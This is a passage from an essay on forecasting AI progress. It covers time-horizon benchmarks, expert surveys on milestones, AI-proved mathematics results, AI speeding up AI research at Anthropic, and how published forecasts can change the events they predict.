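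AI companies control much of the other evidence. They stopped reporting MMLU scores once the scores had levelled off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the deadline it had set itself for an automated "research intern". It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so an outsider who had forecast that OpenAI would miss the deadline would have had little basis to dispute the announcement.

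### Naam's comparison with company data

Even a sound benchmark with a clear result may be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the companies. He thinks this happens because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they choose more clear-cut tasks than people face at work. METR's own research supports this explanation. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

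The size of the gap depends on which models are compared. Naam calculated factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by comparing 80% horizons for the same models. He also estimates that the leading model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

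OpenAI's figures come from a November post with the same main title as its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), so the kind of task matters as well as its length.

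A rough comparison is also possible at 50% success. If agents complete slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their internal 50% horizon is between two and three hours. The horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 15 times as long. This gap is also large, but about half of Naam's factor of 33.

Naam's essay takes up three objections. One is that some of the tasks in the company data are impossible. An employee might ask an agent to make a bad idea work, or to use a system it can't access, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, the formula for success becomes:

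P(success) = (1 − u) σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the 50% horizon on the tasks that are possible. Suppose again that the 80% horizon on those tasks is a fifth of h. Impossible tasks would then shorten the measured horizons by these factors:

| Impossible tasks | Effect on 80% horizon | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 times shorter | 1.1 times shorter |
| 10% | 2.2 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
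| 15% | 5 times shorter | 1.5 times shorter |
| 19% | 32 times shorter | 1.7 times shorter |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. If 19% were impossible, that would explain nearly all of the gap with OpenAI at 80% success, but only a small part of the gap at 50%. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the factor of 33, but it gives little support to the idea that benchmarks and internal work agree.

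Another objection is that Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours, and the conversion could be wrong. METR's November results suggest that it is approximately right. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would normally go with an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, and 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, just below that range.

It is also possible that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. That might help explain the factors of 133 and 177, which involve the leading model from any company, but it can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do better at everyday work.

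Part of the gap may also come from whose time is used to measure task length. METR's contractors are new to each task, and METR says their times probably overestimate what an expert would need. A job that takes a newcomer all day might take two hours for an employee who knows the code. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by their own employees' time, the same job counts as a shorter task in their data, and the internal horizon is shorter even if the agent performs equally well.

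### What a correct score forecast supports

Someone who had correctly predicted a 40-hour time horizon for November 2026 would have been right that the best models can complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a week and that a program can score. They could also say that these models are better at such work than models with 12-hour horizons, since a change of scale doesn't change the models' ranking.

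Forecasters couldn't conclude that the newer models are three times as capable, because tripling the time a task takes a person doesn't raise its difficulty by a fixed amount. They also couldn't conclude that an agent will complete half of the week-long projects in a software company. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours.

To predict how much work AI will do, it is better to ask about the work directly, for instance what share of those research tasks OpenAI's agents will complete a year from now. This is closer to what most people want to know, but OpenAI chooses the tasks and decides whether to publish the results, so the answer is harder to check than a score on a benchmark run by an outside organisation.

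## Forecasting the date of a first achievement

A forecaster needs only a trend to predict a level, such as next year's best score on a test, but predicting the date of an achievement also requires a threshold, the level at which the achievement becomes possible. Some questions include the threshold, such as "When will a model score 90%?" But nobody knows how capable a model has to be to prove a famous conjecture until a model proves it.

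### From a threshold to a date

Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 150 and rises by 15 points a year, and a forecaster expects some feat to become possible at 180. The wait is:

years = (threshold − current level) / slope

A score that is 30 points below the threshold and rises 15 points a year will reach it in two years. If the threshold could be 10 points higher or lower, the date could be 8 months later or earlier. If the score rose half as fast, the same 10 points would move the date by 16 months.

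| Points per year | Wait if threshold is 170 | 180 | 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 15 | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| 7.5 | 32 months | 48 months | 64 months |

Overestimating the slope throws the date off by more than underestimating it by the same factor. With the threshold at 180, halving the slope adds two years to the wait, while doubling it shortens the wait by only one. A range of dates should therefore usually extend further on the late side. New information about the pace of progress can also move a date a long way, as when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast for automated AI research forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

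Even when the threshold is known, the dates people predict for reaching it don't always fit their own forecasts of the trend. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. But the median expert forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two expert medians imply that the horizon would double only every two and a half to three years. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems at least as likely that they answered the two questions separately without comparing their answers. METR's results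 from November 2026 suggest that the best models were already close to eight hours.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when they expect AI to reach particular milestones in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, described by Grace, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), went to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15%. The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, gives the 2022 sample as 738. The latest round, from December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents, and its results came out in 2026.

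Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. These choices matter most for distant dates. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and for the automation of jobs the last of those years was 50 years away, so any later date for this group comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

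Two of the questions asked when machines would outperform people at everything. One asked about all tasks, the other about all occupations.

| Round | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The broader sample in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the two conferences that the 2022 survey had covered gave very similar answers to the rest.

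The forecast dates for specific tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of success moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the researchers seem to have had a firmer idea of when AI could do a particular task than of when it could do everything.

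In 2023, the forecast date for "all occupations" was 69 years later than the one for "all tasks", and in 2022 the gap was 104 years. Such a gap is hard to defend, because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too, or come close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when the machines could do the work.

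The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For all tasks, the date given a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. The survey averages the two into a single date, which hides the disagreement.

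Both wording effects are larger than the 13-year shift the 2023 survey is known for. The shift is still better evidence than the date, because the wording stayed almost the same between rounds. Even in the format that gave later dates, the 2023 estimate for the milestone was 34 years away, compared with 37 for both formats combined in 2022.

The dates researchers forecast haven't moved steadily in one direction either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. That is sooner than the date from AI Impacts' first round, though the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

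### Unsolved mathematics

Mathematics has provided the clearest test of these date forecasts. In 2023, the surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years (about 2045) and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years (about 2050). In the December 2024 round, according to Todd, the median for a problem of that kind was about 2054. The 2050 and 2054 estimates may have been calculated slightly differently, but the forecast date evidently hadn't moved closer after a year that included the first reasoning model.

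In 2025, the LEAP panel forecast an easier version of the question, in which AI only had to "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% for 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

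OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. Its agents had proved that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can in finite time develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the case without such a force is still open. An OpenAI model checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

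More results followed within weeks. On October 6, OpenAI announced solutions to over a hundred other open problems. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, developed with Anthropic's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls the proof machine-verified and lists it among several results from ten days in November, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty.

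The 2024 survey's median was therefore about 28 years too late. The forecast seems less far off when stated as a probability. If the chance of a solution had been the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would have meant about a 4% chance by September 2026. But someone planning around 2054 would not have known that the forecast allowed even that much chance of an early solution.

#### The assumption that failed

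Todd gives two reasons for his low estimate. He didn't expect scores on FrontierMath to rise so quickly. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he overestimated how capable a model had to be.

Todd's forecast of the trend was only three to four years too late. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and models reached 94% in September 2026. That error is far too small to explain why the survey's date was 28 years too late, unless the surveyed researchers expected much slower progress than he did.

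The LEAP experts expected models to answer most of the hardest test questions years before they could contribute to a major discovery. Their median forecast was a 75% score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but only a 20% chance that AI would have helped solve a Millennium Prize problem by then. That chance would have reached 50% sometime in the 2030s. Instead, the 94% score and the Navier–Stokes proof came in the same month.

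Mathematicians' reactions to the October results suggest one reason the gap was smaller than expected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique he has used to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found this technique, along with two papers that built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as possible. If new results often come from using known methods in unexpected places, a model that has mastered those methods may already be close to finding new results. But two examples from one mathematician can't show how often this happens, and Sauer also called the solutions deeply creative.

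Some of the people closest to the subject had not expected it either. Another contributor, Tim Santens, wrote that he had thought "Quasi-Riemann", one of the October results and a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The proof of the full hypothesis came about six weeks after that result. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

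An early date was also more likely because six Millennium Prize problems were open and solving any one was enough. If each had a 5% chance of being solved by a given date, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one solution would be 26%. If all six depended on the same advance in AI, the chance could be as low as 5%. Forecasters who based their estimate on a typical problem, or on the most famous one, would have guessed too late.

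The threshold also depends on spending. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That is roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. Estimates of the cost start at $10 million, or at $15 million in Aaronson's account. A model may need to be much better to solve a problem in one attempt than to solve it with 10,000 agents, so a forecaster had to predict the budget as well as the ability. The survey partly avoided this by asking when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, the right answer may have been a little earlier than September 2026.

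#### Which event counts as the solution

The answer still depends on how the question is worded. The survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Several mathematicians coordinated the Navier–Stokes agents, though not as subject experts, and the proof built on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had pioneered. A strict judge might ask exactly what the coordinators told the agents. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann hypothesis and worked with the AI for about six weeks, so that proof fails the survey's test but easily passes LEAP's.

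A question about the prize itself would have a much later answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and passed a two-year review, so the earliest possible date for a prize is late 2028. OpenAI has said it won't seek one.

People can also change what counts as the achievement after the fact. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said to start worrying when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He complains that sceptics now set a new threshold as soon as AI passes the old one. Some revision is reasonable, because a milestone can turn out to require less general ability than people thought. But a forecaster who writes the threshold down in advance at least has to admit to changing it.

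The researchers in the 2023 survey also seem to have misjudged the order of achievements. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, ten years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem. AI solved such a problem 14 years before the date they gave for the wiring, so either the order was wrong or both dates were far too late.

### Dates that came too early

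For most of AI's history, the famous forecasting errors were predictions of dates that were too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened by 1968, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

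Simon and Newell were optimistic about theorems because, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved dozens of theorems from a standard logic textbook. They assumed that a machine able to prove known theorems would soon prove important new ones. Many forecasters in 2024 and 2025 assumed that the second ability would come long after the first. Both assumptions were wrong, which is a reason to be wary of correcting the newer error by always assuming a short gap.

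Recent predictions by prominent people have also often been too early. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and graded four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
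- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The one correct prediction was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The correct prediction concerned a fixed test that a company could enter whenever its model was ready, whereas replacing radiologists or putting agents to work also depends on employers, regulators and customers. Someone who forecasts the technology accurately can therefore still predict its use much too early.

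A grade of "missed" also leaves out the size of the error. Measured in years, some confident predictions that failed were far closer than the cautious ones:

| Forecast | Forecast date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer is chess champion | by 1968 | 1997 | about 30 years too early |
| Aidan McLau: OpenAI model solves a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance during 2025 | September 2026 | 8 months too early |
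| AI researchers, 2023: AI can solve a famous open problem | about 2050 | by September 2026 | at least 23 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2024: the same | about 2054 | by September 2026 | at least 27 years too late |

Todd finds that company leaders have lately been too optimistic, but only slightly. Over the 18 months to October 2026, he says, something they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months. Multiplying their waiting times by one to three would therefore have worked well. That rule comes from a period of unusually fast progress and mostly from short-range forecasts. It would not have corrected Simon's forecast of machines that can do any human work within twenty years, since even tripling the wait gives 2025, which was still too early.

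## When AI speeds up AI research and forecasts change events

Extending a trend can mislead because the pace of progress may depend on how far AI has already come and on what people expect it to do next. Better models can speed up progress by helping to build their successors, and people may respond to a forecast by accelerating, slowing or regulating the work it describes.

### How feedback moves a date

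Measure progress in years at the old pace, so that x = 10 means as much improvement as used to take ten years. If the speed of progress depends on the level reached, a simple equation is:

dx/dt = s·e^(bx)

Here s is today's speed relative to the old pace, and b is the strength of the feedback. With b = 0.1, each further old-pace year of progress raises the speed by about 10%. If b is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than AI makes researchers more productive. The wait until progress reaches X is then:

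wait = (1 − e^(−bX)) / (bs)

Suppose progress already runs at twice the old pace and a milestone lies ten old-pace years away.

| Feedback strength b | Progress after one year | Speed after one year | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 8.6 years |
| −0.05 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.5 years |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 years |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 years |

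After a year, the top and bottom rows differ by only 0.4 old-pace years of progress, but they reach the milestone more than five years apart. A forecaster would need very precise measurements to tell early on which row was right. With a positive b, the equation also reaches infinity at a finite date (five years away in the bottom row), so it must stop being accurate before then.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The middle link is weak if researchers can't get enough computing power for their experiments, in which case even a huge increase in labour would add little to that effort.

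### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this feedback at a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

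The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

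METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's staff saw that evidence, but they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and they didn't all agree on the conclusion.

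The assessment also revealed information that outside forecasters had lacked. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

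If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each normally supplies half the growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
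2. Better methods come from labour and from computing power for experiments. If progress on methods is proportional to √(labour × computing power), tripling it with labour alone takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. This brings her to roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty.

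In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 10. But the polls are weak support for that estimate. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people answer such questions unreliably.

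### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had built a model of this feedback, and its dates had already moved in both directions. Its scenario AI 2027 showed AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because a date in a scenario isn't a median forecast, but the early results also pointed to a delay. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

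By the end of March 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028. AI Futures attributes the change partly to new models and METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, the shorter estimate takes 15 months off ten doublings, and the lower threshold takes off about six more. Part of the revision therefore came from a judgment about what the milestone requires, which he could not have derived from a trend.

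In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier and felt "somewhat more confident". They had added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, but nobody knew the current value well. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's estimate as 2, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With 1 subtracted from each, the highest figure is 75 times the lowest, a gap of more than six doublings.

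METR's assessment came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if it was right, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive on the team, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. In August he had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Now everyone on the team expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

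They supported the new date with several extrapolations, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The extrapolations are less independent than they look, because several use figures from Anthropic. The forecasters got the February date by running the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Few matched, so that date depends heavily on combinations of assumptions they had considered unlikely. It moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2.

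Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They infer that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have raised research productivity by a larger factor than before. A forecast that assumes a constant factor would miss this increase. Others had also expected less, and Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, so some of the surprise was avoidable.

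In an earlier survey, from 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about an even larger acceleration. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. With so few participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians.

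A doubled pace at one company doesn't settle that question, which requires a tripled pace sustained for two years. If the old pace was the same in both studies, and progress ran at twice that pace at the start of 2027, the feedback strength b would have to be about 0.15 to meet the condition by the end of 2028, which is higher than any value in the table above.

### How much the evidence can bear

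The 4% figure can be a reason to doubt the update. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true speed-up were smaller. By Bayes' rule, the probability then rises from 4% to only 20%. Forecasters who moved much further must have either thought METR's evidence was stronger than this or put little trust in their own model.

The acceleration could also have a cause other than AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had a single jump of about the same size, so Anthropic's may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers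 fits this explanation. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI might rebut it, but Anthropic redacted them.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published data and found that they also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, though the error bars are wide and there are few models. dprkay also notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted by METR favoured a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted. But the unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a jump alone, and dprkay still thinks a recent doubling is probably right.

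Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one might expect clearer signs of a speedup at OpenAI, which has similar models. But OpenAI's researchers could be running better experiments, or could lack the computing power to run more. On November 24, METR analysed a sudden improvement in OpenAI's loss from pretraining, a model's initial training on text. *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once.

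Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts that AI caused it should conclude that ordinary research yields more progress than expected, which strengthens another link in the feedback loop. He considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out the most severe bottlenecks, though one could still appear later. Mowshowitz (2026) also takes a position between the two camps in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

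If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope. Strong feedback would make the line steeper. But a feedback strength of 0.1 adds only about 12% to the first year's progress, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so a year of new scores may not be enough to tell whether nostalgebraist is right.

### Predictions that change the outcome

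A forecast about people can change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. In a 1936 essay, he described self-defeating predictions, such as Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer, which helped spread organised labour and so worked against that outcome.

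Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put this into mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model with parameters θ changes the world, so the data z it will face come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model itself. Its expected loss is:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from using it, no other model would have a lower loss. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that results from using that model. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

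Suppose a published probability p attracts investment, so that the real chance of an AI milestone becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40% is stable, because publishing it makes the real chance exactly 40%. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2 + 0.1p. A forecast of 40% therefore has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 0% has a better one of 0.20, even though the real chance is then 20%. The Brier score no longer rewards honesty, because forecasters can improve their scores by making the outcome easier to predict.

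The clearest documented case from 2026 of a forecast changing events is at Anthropic. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy has a threshold, which is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The expectation therefore changed the company's formal risk status, but it may or may not have changed the pace of training.

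The calls for a slowdown are less directly linked to forecasts. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. This argument relies at least partly on what was already happening inside companies. Lifland and colleagues, however, urge a pause because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If companies followed their advice, their forecast would help make itself wrong.

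The claim that such forecasts have slowed anything is still conjecture. A company that halts a training run after a security failure is reacting to the failure, even if its managers have read the forecasts. Lawmakers who propose limits on AI may be responding to forecasts, but also to accidents, lobbying or voters' worries about jobs. Showing that a forecast had influence would require evidence that people would have acted differently without it.

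Forecasts could also speed up development if companies that expect AI to automate research soon spend more on making it happen. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish raised a related worry about METR's evidence, arguing that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is evidence of a motive for secrecy, but it doesn't show that development actually sped up.

### Forecasting under a stated condition

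Forecasters can partly avoid these problems by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. People can then use the forecast date to decide whether to slow down, and the forecast would not be wrong if they did, because it assumed no such slowdown.

Conditional forecasts also help show where forecasters disagree. In the 2025 survey, METR asked participants to suppose that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Much of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level. The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters'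 medians were below 0.5% and the experts' were above 18%, and supposing a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap.

Such forecasts are harder to score because a substantial slowdown voids them, and somebody has to decide what counts as "substantial". The forecasts that can still be scored are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly.

Suppose fast and moderate progress are equally likely:

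| | Fast progress | Moderate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people slow AI down | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone if they don't | 90% | 30% |

If nobody could slow AI down, the chance of the milestone would be 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. But in the cases where people could slow it down and choose not to, moderate progress is more common, so the milestone happens only 48% of the time. A forecaster who correctly gave 60% for a world where no slowdown was possible would look overconfident when scored on the cases that resolved.

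## Why a discovery cannot be described before it is made

A forecaster can make a forecast conditional on nobody slowing AI down, because everyone already knows what a slowdown would be. New ideas also change the pace of AI, but a forecaster can't list them as conditions, because nobody has had them yet. The philosopher Karl Popper used this difficulty in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to argue that nobody can predict the course of history. His argument works against detailed descriptions of future ideas, but is much weaker against the scores and dates that AI forecasters usually predict.

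### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to predict the stages of history from laws of development. The core of his case has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

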